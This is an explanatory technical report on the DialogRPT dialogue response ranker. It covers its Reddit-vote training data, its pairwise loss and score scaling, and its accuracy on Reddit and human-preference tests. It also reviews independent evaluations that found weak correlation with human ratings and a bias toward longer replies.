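The 88 million feedback pairs are not all independent judgements, because the same two comments can appear in the Width, Depth and Updown sets, and one very popular comment can be the higher-ranked one in many pairs. The number of distinct comments must be smaller than 88 million, though Gao and colleagues do not report it.

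All the training pairs came from Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012. For each task, the researchers set aside 1,024 pairs from 2012 for validation and 5,000 pairs from 2013 for testing. No post appears in more than one of these sets, so the ranker could not do well by memorizing discussions from training.

This separation is incomplete because the ranker started from DialoGPT, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on Reddit comments from 2005 to 2017, a period that includes the test year. DialoGPT's training data did not include votes, but it treated every path through a discussion as a separate conversation, so a comment with many branches of replies below it could appear many times. DialoGPT might therefore have learned to assign higher probabilities to comments with high Width. The leak seems to have been small, since DialoGPT's own probabilities were almost useless for predicting which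 reply had the higher Width.

### Turning text into a score

DialoGPT reads text from left to right as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, it computes 1,024 numbers that summarise the text up to that point, and uses them to predict the next token. DialogRPT uses the same model but replaces the prediction step. It reads the context followed by the response, multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers at the last token by a weight, and adds up the results to get a single score, h. Training adjusted the new weights and all of DialoGPT's existing parameters together.

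Because the ranker gives each response a single score, a chatbot can rank ten candidates by scoring each one once and sorting the results. A model that could only compare two responses at a time would need up to 45 comparisons, one for each pair.

Each DialogRPT model has 354.8 million parameters. Gao and colleagues describe it as having 12 layers, but this must be a mistake. With the model's width and vocabulary, 24 layers give 354.8 million parameters, while 12 would give about 204 million. The medium-sized DialoGPT they started from also has 24 layers, and the configuration file for the released ranker on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 24.

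A more important limit is the length of the ranker's input. The training settings in Microsoft Research's guide allow only 50 tokens, or roughly 40 English words, for the context and response together, although in theory the context is the whole path from the original post to the message being answered. Longer text is cut from the beginning, so with a 20-token response, the model receives only the last 30 tokens of the conversation. If the response is longer than 50 tokens, the model receives none of the context and loses the beginning of the response too.

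This makes it harder for the ranker to adapt to a particular community's taste. A question in r/askscience may need a different kind of answer from the same question in r/AskMen, but the post that would show which community it is often gets removed first. The limit suits short chatbot exchanges better than long Reddit discussions.

Training used batches of 256 pairs and ran at about 330,000 pairs an hour on four graphics processors. Each model took around 70 hours to stop improving on the validation pairs. At that speed, 70 hours covers about 23 million pairs, roughly one pass through the Width data but little more than half of the Updown data. If these averages hold for the Updown model, it stopped improving before it had been trained on all the available pairs, so adding more of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

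### What the loss rewards

The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is lower when the model ranks a pair correctly. For a winning response with score h₊ and a losing one with score h₋, the model's probability that the winner beats the loser is

p = exp(h₊) / ( exp(h₊) + exp(h₋) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(h₊ − h₋)) )

and the loss for the pair is −log p. The total is the sum over all the pairs in a batch. Reward models for RLHF use the same formula.

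If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.2, then exp(1.2) is 3.320 and exp(0.2) is 1.221, so p = 3.320 / 4.541 = 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. Swapping the two scores would lower the probability to 0.269 and raise the loss to 1.313.

Training raises h₊ and lowers h₋ with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.269 in the example. Once the winner leads by 4, p is 0.982 and the strength falls to 0.018, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

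The loss does not depend on how much more feedback one comment received than the other. A pair with 2,500 points against 1 counts the same in training as a pair with 25 points against 1. This stops the few very popular comments from dominating the training, but it also means that h does not predict a number of votes or replies.

The loss depends only on the gap between the winner's score and the loser's, and it falls as the winner's lead widens. Gao and colleagues describe it as raising the winner's score while lowering the loser's, though it also falls when both scores rise, provided the winner's rises more. They stress that the formula has to include the loser, because a loss that only rewarded high scores for winners would let the model give every response a high score and learn nothing.

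Since only the gap matters, adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probability. Adding 2 to each score in the example gives 3.2 and 2.2. This multiplies both exponentials by exp(2), which cancels from the fraction, so the probability is still 0.731. The added number could even differ between contexts, because the loss only compares responses to the same context. Training therefore determines the gaps between those responses' scores, but not their absolute values.

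When they use the ranker, however, Gao and colleagues put each score separately through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−h)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They then treat the result as a probability. The example shows the difficulty:

| Change to both scores | h of winner and loser | Sigmoid of each | Probability that the winner beats the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 and 0.2 | 0.769 and 0.550 | 0.731 |
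| Add 2 | 3.2 and 2.2 | 0.961 and 0.900 | 0.731 |
| Subtract 3 | −1.8 and −2.8 | 0.142 and 0.057 | 0.731 |

All three versions fit the training pair equally well, yet the sigmoid of the winner's score ranges from 0.142 to 0.961. The output layer's design doesn't help to fix the scale. The layer has no constant term, according to a developer's note reproduced in Lightrun's *Sharing Microsoft's DialogRPT (new dialog ranking model)*, and including one would have made no difference because it would have cancelled from every comparison.

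In practice, the scores are not completely arbitrary, because the same parameters score responses in every context. A response that loses in almost every context will tend to get a low score in all of them. But the training objective does not require a score of 0.6 to correspond to a 60% chance of any outcome.

None of this matters when a chatbot uses one feedback model to choose among candidates for one context, because the sigmoid preserves their order. It can matter when developers add or multiply several models' outputs, as Gao and colleagues do when they combine the feedback models with the human-like model, because the balance between the models then depends on where each one's scale lies. It can also matter when developers average scores from many contexts, as they might when using the rankers as an evaluation metric, which Microsoft Research suggests.

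### Accuracy on Reddit feedback

The main test measured pairwise accuracy on the 5,000 held-out pairs for each signal. Gao and colleagues compared DialogRPT with forward and reverse perplexity, calculated with DialoGPT and its reverse model, and with two simpler baselines:

- The length baseline gives a response the average feedback of training responses of the same length.
- The bag-of-words baseline gives every word the average feedback rank of the replies that contain it, then averages over the words in the response. It ignores word order and the context.

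| Method | Width | Depth | Updown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward perplexity | 51.3% | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Reverse perplexity | 57.1% | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| Length | 59.5% | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| Bag of words | 59.6% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| DialogRPT | 75.2% | 69.5% | 68.3% |

With 5,000 pairs, random guessing would usually score within 1.4 percentage points of 50%, so forward perplexity is indistinguishable from guessing on all three signals. This supports the original complaint about training chatbots only to predict the next reply, since a reply's predictability is almost no guide to how people will react to it. The comparison somewhat disadvantages DialoGPT, though, because Zhang and colleagues had removed conversations with web links from its training data, and links attract both votes and direct replies.

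A bag-of-words model beat both kinds of perplexity. Length alone predicted Width almost as well as the bag of words did, but was much weaker for Depth and Updown. DialogRPT improved on the bag of words by 15.6 points for Width and about 11 points each for Depth and Updown, but it still picked the wrong reply in a quarter of the Width pairs and nearly a third of the Updown pairs.

These percentages cover only pairs of comments with a clear difference in feedback. The evaluation commands in Microsoft Research's guide apply the margins of 20 points for Updown and 4 replies for Width and Depth. Accuracy on all pairs of neighbouring comments would almost certainly be lower. DialogRPT's 68.3% is also not directly comparable with the 59.1% average that Jaech and colleagues reported for karma, because their lists of ten consecutive comments included many with nearly equal scores.

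Gao and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between DialogRPT's ordering of responses and the actual ordering. It was 0.357 for Width, 0.317 for Depth and 0.295 for Updown, compared with 0.234, 0.187 and 0.134 for the bag-of-words model. DialogRPT is again the best method, but the correlations are modest. Its predicted order for Width correlates with the true order about as strongly as Width correlates with Updown across Reddit.

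### Predicting one signal from another

Gao and colleagues tested each feedback model on Width, Depth and Updown. If all three signals reflected one underlying quality, a model trained on any of them would predict the others equally well.

| Model trained on | Tested on Width | Tested on Depth | Tested on Updown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 76.4% | 69.3% | 60.1% |
| Depth | 74.9% | 70.1% | 58.8% |
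| Updown | 65.9% | 60.2% | 68.3% |

(The accuracies of the Width and Depth models on their own signals are about a point higher than in the main test, a difference that the researchers do not explain.)

The Width and Depth models are almost interchangeable. The Depth model predicts Width even better than it predicts Depth, which suggests that Width is easier to predict. That makes sense, since the number of direct replies depends on how readers react to the response, while the length of a chain also depends on what the people in it write to each other.

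The Width model is about eight points less accurate than the Updown model at predicting votes, and the Updown model is about ten points worse than the Width model at predicting direct replies. Gao and colleagues call the Updown model's performance on Width and Depth poor, which is fair compared with the specialised models. Still, its 65.9% accuracy on Width is well above the 59.6% of a bag-of-words model built from Width data, so something in the text predicts both votes and replies. It could be quality or whatever gets a comment noticed early, and these tests cannot separate the two.

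The feedback models learned little about relevance because both replies in every training pair answered the context, so relevance seldom helped to predict the winner. When they had to choose between a real reply and a random comment from elsewhere on Reddit, they were right only 51% to 53% of the time. DialogRPT therefore needed a separate human-like model. Gao and colleagues did not report a test with the context removed, so it is unknown how much of the feedback models' accuracy depends on the conversation.

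### Which words and replies score well

The bag-of-words baseline shows which words Reddit users responded to. Words that went with more direct replies included "anyone", "who", "why", "guys" and "everyone", and the placeholder for a web link. Those that went with long reply chains were mostly question words such as "how", "why" and "what", along with the question mark. Gao and colleagues explain that questions tend to prolong a conversation, while comments addressed to a broad audience draw more direct replies than those aimed at particular people.

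The list for highly upvoted comments also includes links and "everyone", but instead of question words it has "picture", "years", "our" and "we". Perhaps these words often appear in comments that share something, such as an image or an experience, which a reader can appreciate without having anything to add.

The words "lol", "awesome" and "upvote" appear on the low-feedback list for all three signals. They are typical of short reactions that give other readers nothing to answer or vote for. "Funny" was associated with fewer upvotes, but people write it when reacting to somebody else's joke, and averaging over single words can't identify jokes that never use the word, so the result doesn't mean that Reddit users dislike jokes.

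"Thanks" is on the low list for Width, and "thank" is on the low list for Depth. Thanking someone often ends an exchange politely, so few people reply. This is a reason for caution about using replies to measure the quality of a chatbot's responses, because a ranker trained to predict replies will mark down a good way to finish a conversation.

These lists describe the Reddit data rather than the neural model. To show that DialogRPT had learned similar patterns, Gao and colleagues gave it five possible responses to "I love NLP!" The scores are sigmoid values, and each column's highest is in bold.

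| Response | Width | Depth | Updown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me too! | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| It's super useful and more and more powerful! | 0.054 | 0.164 | 0.296 |
| Can you tell me how it works? | 0.644 | **0.696** | 0.348 |
| Can anyone recommend a nice review paper? | **0.687** | 0.562 | 0.332 |
| An offer of a free textbook, with "(URL)" in place of the link | 0.319 | 0.409 | **0.612** |

"Me too!" scores lowest in every column. Giving a reason for the enthusiasm raises the scores, but asking a question raises the reply scores much more. Length can't explain this, since both questions are shorter than the statement about usefulness. The request for a review paper has many possible short answers, which fits its high Width. The other question asks how NLP works, and explaining that could take several turns, which fits its high Depth. The textbook offer scores highest only on Updown, and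 the researchers suggest that people would upvote it out of gratitude.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the model had merely learned to reward links, which could explain the textbook's score. They deleted "(URL)" from the response, and the score fell only slightly. The test covers a single sentence, but it suggests that the offer of something useful counted for more than the link.

Two of the best responses are plainly written for a forum. "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" makes sense in front of a crowd but sounds odd in a private conversation. The textbook offer is helpful only if there is a textbook, but a chatbot with no book to link to would get the same score for the same sentence.

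The scores are better suited to comparing two responses to the same context than to estimating one response's chance of an upvote, because training never fixed their absolute scale. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-updown*, the summary page for the released model, nevertheless describes the score as how likely a response is to be upvoted, which would give the textbook offer, at 0.612, a 61% chance. Converting its score and the 0.171 for "Me too!" back to h gives about 0.46 and −1.58. The gap of 2.03 corresponds to an 88% probability that the textbook offer gets a higher Updown than "Me too!"

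The released models give somewhat different scores from the published ones. The Updown model scores "Me too!" at 0.111 instead of 0.171, and the textbook offer at 0.613, almost unchanged. This raises the implied probability that the textbook offer wins from 88% to 93%. For the request for a review paper, Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-width* gives a Width score of 0.701, close to the published 0.687, but its *DialogRPT-depth* gives a Depth score of 0.724, well above the published 0.562. The large contrast between questions and "Me too!" appears in both versions. The smaller difference in Depth between the two questions is less reliable, because the published gap was 0.134 and one question's score changed by 0.162 between versions.

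## Scoring machine-written replies against human judgement

DialogRPT's feedback models were trained on pairs of human-written Reddit comments, so they had no examples of the mistakes that machines make. Reddit users have usually read the message they are answering, but DialoGPT's replies could change the subject or ask about something the previous message had already said. Nothing in their training taught the feedback models to score such replies lower, and they could barely tell a real reply from a random comment.

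*Alquist 4.0* (2021) describes an Alexa Prize chatbot whose developers used votes alone to rank replies written by DialoGPT. The chatbot, Alquist, used these replies for messages that its hand-written dialogues did not cover. DialoGPT wrote five replies for each context, and the Updown model picked one. The developers checked the chosen replies to 100 contexts. With their best version of DialoGPT, they rejected 23% of the replies, including 11% that were unrelated to the conversation and 10% that repeated information already in it. For example, one user said "I have never been abroad", and the bot asked whether they had ever been to Canada. The developers tried no other ranker on these replies, so the result does not show how many of the rejected replies another ranker would have avoided. They wrote that they knew of no easy way to deal with unrelated replies, although DialogRPT included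 a model for judging relevance.

### Multiplying two scores

Gao and colleagues wanted a chatbot to send replies that were both human-like and preferred. They split the probability of this into two factors:

P(preferred and human-like | context) = P(preferred | human-like, context) × P(human-like | context)

This is the standard rule for the probability that two things are both true. A feedback model supplies the first factor, which is conditional on the reply being one a person might have written. The condition is needed because the model learned only from human comments, so its score makes sense only for such replies. The human-like model supplies the second factor, which the researchers call π₀.

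When the scores are multiplied, a very low value of either one gives a reply a low final score. Suppose a reply asks an interesting question that has nothing to do with the conversation, so its feedback score is 0.7 but its π₀ is 0.1. Its product is 0.07, and it loses to a duller reply with a feedback score of 0.3 and a π₀ of 0.45, whose product is 0.135. Adding the scores would put the irrelevant question first, 0.8 to 0.75, because a high feedback score makes up for a low π₀ more easily in a sum.

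The equation is exact, but DialogRPT's sigmoid scores are not true probabilities, so their product is better understood as a sensible scoring rule. Under this rule, an obviously machine-written reply gets no credit even if people would prefer it. This mattered little for DialoGPT, whose unusual replies were mostly bad, but a chatbot that wrote more clearly than Reddit users do could score lower for it.

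### Training the human-like model

The human-like model has the same design as the feedback models, but it was trained on pairs to score a real reply above either a random Reddit comment or DialoGPT's reply to the context. DialoGPT wrote its replies with top-k decoding, which draws each word at random from a fixed number of the most likely ones.

Some of DialoGPT's replies were as good as real comments, so the researchers were wary of teaching the ranking model that human replies are always better than machine replies. When they paired human replies with generated ones, they therefore used only "highly-rated" human replies as winners. They do not define the term, but it presumably refers to votes.

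They then tested all the models on two tasks, telling a real reply from a random comment and telling a real reply from one by DialoGPT. In the last row of the table, the score is the unweighted average of the three feedback scores, multiplied by the human-like score.

| Model | Real reply or random comment | Real reply or DialoGPT's |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 51.7% | 64.4% |
| Depth | 51.2% | 64.7% |
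| Updown | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| Human-like, trained on random fakes only | 84.3% | 41.3% |
| Human-like, trained on both kinds | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Feedback and human-like combined | 75.8% | 82.1% |

A model trained only on random fakes did worse than chance against DialoGPT, ranking the machine's reply above the person's 59% of the time. It had learned to measure relevance, and DialoGPT's replies were often more obviously relevant than real ones. In an earlier evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, judges also slightly preferred DialoGPT's reranked replies to real comments on relevance. The best version of DialoGPT even had a higher BLEU overlap with other human replies than real comments did, presumably because it stayed close to the typical answer. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports a similar bias in current reward models, which often rate stories by large language models above stories by people.

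Adding the 5.3 million generated fakes raised accuracy against DialoGPT from 41.3% to 88.0% and slightly improved accuracy against random comments. Gao and colleagues also tested a harder version of the relevance task. They took Reddit contexts with more than five real replies, mixed those replies with an equal number of random comments, and counted how many real ones each ranker put in the top half. A version of the model trained only on random fakes put 88.6% of them there, compared with 77.5% for reverse perplexity and 71.4% for BLEURT, a learned similarity measure that was allowed to compare each candidate with the other real replies.

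The feedback models' accuracy of 64% to 67% against DialoGPT is more surprising, since nobody had trained them on machine text. The researchers took it as a sign that DialoGPT's replies were less engaging than people's. That may be right, but if the human replies in this test were also highly rated, as in training, the feedback models could have done well just by recognising popular comments. The researchers do not say how they chose the human replies.

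Multiplying the human-like model's scores by the feedback scores made it worse at both tasks. Its accuracy against random comments fell from 86.4% to 75.8%, so the feedback scores must have overturned a correct choice in at least one pair in ten. An attractive question from an unrelated thread can evidently outscore a relevant but ordinary reply.

### Other generators and other ways of sampling

Microsoft Research released the human-like part of DialogRPT as two models, one trained against random comments and one against DialoGPT's replies. Its guide gives an expected accuracy of about 98% for the model trained against DialoGPT, while the paper gives 88.0% for the joint model. Readers could take either figure to mean that DialogRPT had learned to recognise human writing in general.

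Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared two classifiers in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, a follow-up by four of the five people behind DialogRPT. One was their earlier classifier, which had learned from DialoGPT's replies, and the other was a new one trained to be harder to fool. They tested both on replies from other machine sources. These included greedy decoding, in which a generator always picks the most likely next word; GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2; and a "parrot" that repeated an earlier message from the conversation.

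| Source of the machine replies | Original classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, greedy | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| DialoGPT, sampling | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-3, greedy | 69.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, sampling | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Parrot | 97.7% | 96.7% |

The original classifier did worse than chance on sampled replies, even those from DialoGPT, the generator it had trained on. The training replies were also generated with some randomness, but the sampling in this test presumably drew on a wider range of words; the paper doesn't give its settings. Changing how DialoGPT selected words hurt the classifier's performance more than replacing DialoGPT with GPT-3. The classifier had apparently learned features of DialoGPT's text under one setting, such as stock phrases, and much less about what makes a reply human.

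To train the new classifier, Gao and colleagues trained a copy of DialoGPT to write replies that the classifier would accept as human, then trained the classifier to reject those replies, and repeated the process for dozens of rounds. In the early rounds, the classifier accepted some odd replies. In the fifth, the generator answered "Why does anything exist?" with mock-biblical nonsense that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". The classifier had not been trained on any fake like it and gave it a high score.

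This weakness matters for response ranking because developers often use sampling to get a varied list of candidates. The human-like model may still be useful for ranking, though. The 2021 task was to tell machine text from human text, whereas a ranker compares machine replies with each other, and a model that misses the most convincing machine text can still put incoherent replies at the bottom. Only human judgements can show whether its ranking matches people's preferences.

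### The human preference test

Gao and colleagues collected judgements on 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same context. Five judges each chose the reply they would prefer to send or receive. They saw the two replies together, with no scores from other readers, so neither reply could benefit from being early or already popular. The set was far smaller than the 88 million feedback pairs from Reddit, but it directly measured the human preferences that the votes were meant to approximate.

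Researchers who train judges on votes do not always check the judges' scores for machine-written text against human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes for human-written Reddit stories. The researchers used it as the reference for scoring machine-written stories, and they caution that no people judged those stories directly.

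To combine the three feedback signals, Gao and colleagues used a weighted sum:

score = π₀ × ( w₁ × Updown + w₂ × Depth + w₃ × Width )

They fitted the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to the judges' choices and left the models unchanged. To avoid testing the weights on the pairs used to fit them, they used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the pairs into ten parts and tests each part with weights fitted on the other nine. The table gives the average accuracy with its standard error, and the correlation between scores and preferences.

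| Scoring method | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward perplexity | 53.9% (± 3.3) | 0.082 |
| Reverse perplexity | 54.8% (± 3.1) | 0.094 |
| Three feedback models, weighted | 62.9% (± 1.4) | 0.201 |
| Human-like × Width | 74.9% (± 0.8) | 0.465 |
| Human-like × Depth | 76.2% (± 0.9) | 0.467 |
| Human-like × Updown | 76.0% (± 0.8) | 0.470 |
| Human-like × three feedback models, weighted | 79.2% (± 1.0) | 0.518 |

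Both kinds of perplexity perform within two standard errors of random guessing, although reranking by reverse perplexity modestly improved DialoGPT's replies in the earlier test by Zhang and colleagues.

The feedback models alone matched the human judgements 62.9% of the time. This is below their 68% to 75% accuracy on Reddit pairs but clearly better than chance, so what they learned from votes and replies carried over to some extent to machine text and to people judging in private. Adding the human-like model raised accuracy by more than 16 points.

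The 79.2% figure is hard to judge because Gao and colleagues do not report how often the judges agreed with each other. If many pairs split the judges three to two, no scoring method could have done much better, but if the judges were nearly always unanimous, the ranker got about a fifth of the easy cases wrong. The instruction to choose the reply they would "prefer to send or receive" also combines two questions, since somebody might enjoy receiving a question about their work without wanting to send one.

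### What the fitted weights reward

In the version without the human-like model, which had an accuracy of 62.9%, the fitted weights were 1.0 for Updown, 0.48 for Depth and −0.50 for Width. Gao and colleagues concluded that people favour replies that are likely to be upvoted and to prolong the conversation, and that do not address too broad an audience. The paper does not give the weights for the best version.

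The five replies to "I love NLP!" show how the formula works. For "Can you tell me how it works?", the published scores are 0.348 for Updown, 0.696 for Depth and 0.644 for Width, so the total is

0.348 + 0.48 × 0.696 − 0.50 × 0.644 = 0.348 + 0.334 − 0.322 = 0.360

The table gives totals for all five replies without the human-like factor, because the researchers did not publish human-like scores for them. For comparison, it also shows the Updown score alone and the average of the three scores.

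| Response | Fitted weights | Updown alone | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An offer of a free textbook | 0.649 | 0.612 | 0.447 |
| Can you tell me how it works? | 0.360 | 0.348 | 0.563 |
| It's super useful and more and more powerful! | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.171 |
| Can anyone recommend a nice review paper? | 0.258 | 0.332 | 0.527 |
| Me too! | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.082 |

With equal weights, the two questions rank highest. With the fitted weights, the textbook offer ranks first by a wide margin and the request for a review paper drops to fourth. That request addresses a crowd, so its low rank is expected under the researchers' interpretation. The order of the second and third replies means little, because their scores are only 0.012 apart and the released models' scores differ from the published ones by more than that.

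The fitted ranking is the same as the one from Updown alone, except that the third and fourth replies change places. It changes so little because the weights for Depth and Width are nearly equal and opposite, so together they add about half the difference between the two scores. The question about how NLP works has high scores for both, which suggest that it would attract replies, but together they add only 0.012 to its total. The two scores raise a reply's total only when its Depth score is higher than its Width score. "It's super useful and more and more powerful!" gains more than the question because its Depth score is 0.110 higher than its Width score, compared with 0.052 for the question.

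The negative weight also does not show that judges disliked replies with high Width scores. The Width and Depth models predict nearly the same thing, and small differences in the data can give such similar inputs large weights of opposite sign. A slightly different set of pairs might produce quite different weights. Gao and colleagues give no margins of error for the weights, so readers can't tell how stable they are. The single-signal results also suggest caution, since the human-like model multiplied by Width was nearly as accurate as the versions with Depth and Updown.

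The researchers also say that Updown correlates best with human preference among the three signals. With the human-like factor included, the correlations were 0.470 for Updown, 0.467 for Depth and 0.465 for Width. Each has a standard error of more than 0.01, so the three are effectively tied. Depth had the highest accuracy. The large weight on Updown is better evidence for their claim, although a weight's size also depends on how widely each model's scores are spread.

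The textbook offer ranks first even if the chatbot has no textbook to link to, and the human-like model probably would not fix this. The question about how NLP works would rank first only if the textbook offer's human-like score were less than about 55% of the question's. That is unlikely, since people often offer useful links on Reddit.

### How much the votes added

Neither the first version of the paper nor the published one gives a preference-test result for the human-like model alone, so the test can't show how much the votes improved the ranking. The feedback models would have added nine percentage points if the human-like model alone agreed with the judges 70% of the time, but nothing if it agreed 79% of the time.

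The reported results are mixed. The feedback models beat chance on their own, so they contain some information about what people prefer. The full combination also beat every version with a single feedback signal by at least three percentage points, or about 30 pairs in 1,000, even though all of them used the same human-like factor. This is the test's best evidence that votes and replies helped, but it isn't conclusive. A weighted combination can vary less from reply to reply than a single score does, which gives the human-like model more influence over the product. Some of the gain could therefore come from reducing the noise that the feedback scores introduced.

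Multiplying the human-like score by either Width or Updown gave nearly the same accuracy, even though these two feedback scores are only weakly correlated on Reddit. That would make sense if the human-like score mostly determined the rankings. It may even have been more accurate alone than when combined with one feedback score, as it was at telling real replies from fakes.

Gao and colleagues conclude that adding human feedback to a ranker can improve on methods that measure only relevance. Their evidence is that DialogRPT outperformed perplexity, which is a weak baseline. The baseline should have been the human-like model, which also largely measures relevance and does so much better than perplexity. The results firmly support a narrower conclusion: a ranker trained on votes needs a separate check on whether a machine's reply is plausible, and the two together agree with people far more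 often than perplexity does.

Testing the human-like model alone would not completely separate out the effect of the votes either, since some of its training examples were highly rated comments. These examples probably had little influence. On pairs of human comments, the model predicted which had the higher Updown only 52.2% of the time, and the version trained without the highly rated examples had the same accuracy.

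At least one team chose not to use the feedback models. *Proto* (2021) describes another Alexa Prize chatbot, which ranked candidate replies with DialogRPT's human-like model and a second relevance model. When a user mentioned playing tennis, the second model ranked a dictionary-style definition of the sport highest, while the human-like model ranked "Tennis is a great sport to play. I love playing it with my friends." highest. The developers did not compare this arrangement with one that included the vote models. They found that the rankers let through some bland, repetitive or false replies, and they added steps to catch replies that contradicted the bot's earlier statements.

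Cross-validation protects against weights that fit only particular pairs, but all ten parts of the data had the same judging instructions and apparently the same generator, DialoGPT. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the best weights may depend on the test set and on what the judges are told to do. The best weights may also depend on how often the generator fails. Many of DialoGPT's candidates were irrelevant or incoherent, so a model that detected those could pick the preferred reply in many pairs. If the generator rarely made such mistakes, the judges would more often choose between two plausible replies, and the ranking would depend more on what the feedback models had learned from votes.

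## How DialogRPT fared in independent tests

Microsoft Research suggested using DialogRPT as an evaluation metric, a program that scores a chatbot's replies in place of human raters. Most outside researchers tested it in that role. They used DialogRPT to score replies that people had already rated, then calculated how closely its scores agreed with the human ratings. This is harder than ranking replies to the same context, which DialogRPT was built to do, because a metric also has to compare replies from different conversations. DialogRPT's training never set a common scale for those comparisons.

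The combined score in the released code also differs from the one that agreed with 79.2% of human judgements in the test by Gao and colleagues. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, give the formula:

score = (Updown + 0.48 × Depth − 0.50 × Width) × ½ × (relevance + human-or-machine)

Here "relevance" is the human-like model trained against random comments, and "human-or-machine" is the one trained against DialoGPT's replies. The weights match those that Gao and colleagues fitted without any human-like factor. Averaging the two human-like models also weakens the check on implausible replies. A fluent reply that ignores the conversation might score 0.05 on relevance and 0.95 on human-or-machine. These average to 0.5, so the reply keeps half of its feedback score.

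### Twenty-three metrics on ten datasets

Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) made the broadest comparison in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, running 23 metrics on ten datasets of rated chatbot conversations. In nine of these datasets, people rated single replies. The table gives the correlation between those ratings and DialogRPT's scores, next to the highest correlation any metric reached on the same dataset. Three of the datasets use conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of written dialogues about everyday life, but each contains different replies.

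| Conversations | Source of the rated replies | DialogRPT | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, set A | Simple generator and people | 0.489 | 0.688 |
| DailyDialog, set B | Simple generator | 0.283 | 0.678 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Stronger generator and retrieval | 0.211 | 0.356 |
| Twitter | Simple generators | 0.170 | 0.369 |
| ConvAI2 | DialoGPT and others | 0.137 | 0.566 |
| TopicalChat | Simple generator | 0.120 | 0.412 |
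| DailyDialog, set C | Stronger generator and retrieval | 0.000 | 0.337 |
| PersonaChat | Simple generators | −0.064 | 0.495 |
| FED | Two advanced chatbots, Meena and Mitsuku | −0.118 | 0.319 |

DialogRPT did not rank first in any of the tests. On PersonaChat and set C of DailyDialog, its scores had no detectable relationship with the ratings, and on FED it had the lowest correlation of the 12 metrics tested. Its best rankings were fifth of 11 on set A and fifth of 21 on EmpatheticDialogues.

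The last column makes the competition look stronger because it shows the best of many metrics for each dataset, not one metric throughout. Yeh and colleagues also found that most metrics did best on the data their own developers had used. GRADE, for example, had the highest correlation on the ConvAI2 part of a dataset that its developers had collected. DialogRPT had no such advantage. Still, it often lost to much simpler methods. METEOR, a formula from 2005 that counts words shared with a reply written by a person, reached 0.336 on TopicalChat and 0.253 on PersonaChat.

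DialogRPT did best on set A, which mixed human replies with replies from an old type of neural generator and gave only one message as context. Recognising clumsy machine text would help a lot on that set, and DialogRPT's human-like models were trained to do something similar. In set B, raters scored only how well each reply fitted the context, which also suits a relevance model. Training on votes may therefore have contributed little to the good results. Yeh and colleagues did not test DialogRPT's parts separately, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

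DialogRPT did better when Yeh and colleagues averaged its scores over all of a chatbot's output and compared whole chatbots. On DSTC6 (the Twitter data) and DSTC9, the two datasets with the most chatbots, these averages correlated with the average human ratings at 0.567 and 0.685. On single conversations from DSTC9, the correlation was only 0.076. The researchers saw the same pattern with other metrics and explained that averaging removes noise from the scores. DialogRPT might therefore help a developer compare two versions of a bot over hundreds of chats, even though its score for any one chat is nearly worthless. The evidence is thin, since neither dataset covered more than 20 chatbots.

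### Scores that follow length

A metric can agree with human ratings without measuring quality. If the better replies in a test happen to be longer, for example, a program that only counts words will agree with the ratings. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, checked for this by correlating several metrics with a reply's length and its perplexity under GPT-2, neither of which depends on the conversation. The table gives the results for DialogRPT.

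| Dataset | Human ratings | Length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | −0.033 | 0.086 | −0.017 |
| TopicalChat | 0.117 | 0.272 | −0.011 |
| DailyDialog | 0.025 | 0.359 | −0.182 |

On all three datasets, DialogRPT's scores were more closely related to length than to people's judgments of the replies. On DailyDialog, the scores also rose slightly as perplexity fell, so DialogRPT tended to favour predictable text, although its developers had wanted a better measure than predictability.

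The first column closely matches the results of Yeh and colleagues, which is expected because Durmus and colleagues used the same code and apparently the same rated replies. The two studies are therefore better counted as one finding that DialogRPT correlates poorly with ratings, plus a new finding about length.

People may prefer longer replies, so a metric's correlation with length is not always a fault. On TopicalChat, a simple combination of length and perplexity predicted the human ratings significantly better than any of the trained metrics. DialogRPT's small success there could come largely from its tendency to score longer replies higher. On DailyDialog, where that tendency was strongest, its scores had almost no relation to the human ratings.

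The preference for longer replies probably comes from Reddit, where a comment's length alone helped to predict its Width. A longer comment gives readers more to respond to, but a long reply to small talk can be tiresome.

### A competition for AI teachers

A 2023 competition put DialogRPT scores to practical use. The organisers, Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, had eight teams write a teacher's next reply in a chat with a student of English (*The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses*, 2023; BEA is the research workshop Building Educational Applications). The 273 test conversations came from real online lessons and were limited to 100 tokens each for copyright reasons.

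Raters could not compare every submission, so Tack and colleagues used two automatic metrics to choose three for human evaluation. The metrics were BERTScore, which measures how similar a reply is in meaning to what the real teacher wrote, and DialogRPT's combined score. They chose these metrics because both were well known, easy to install and reproducible.

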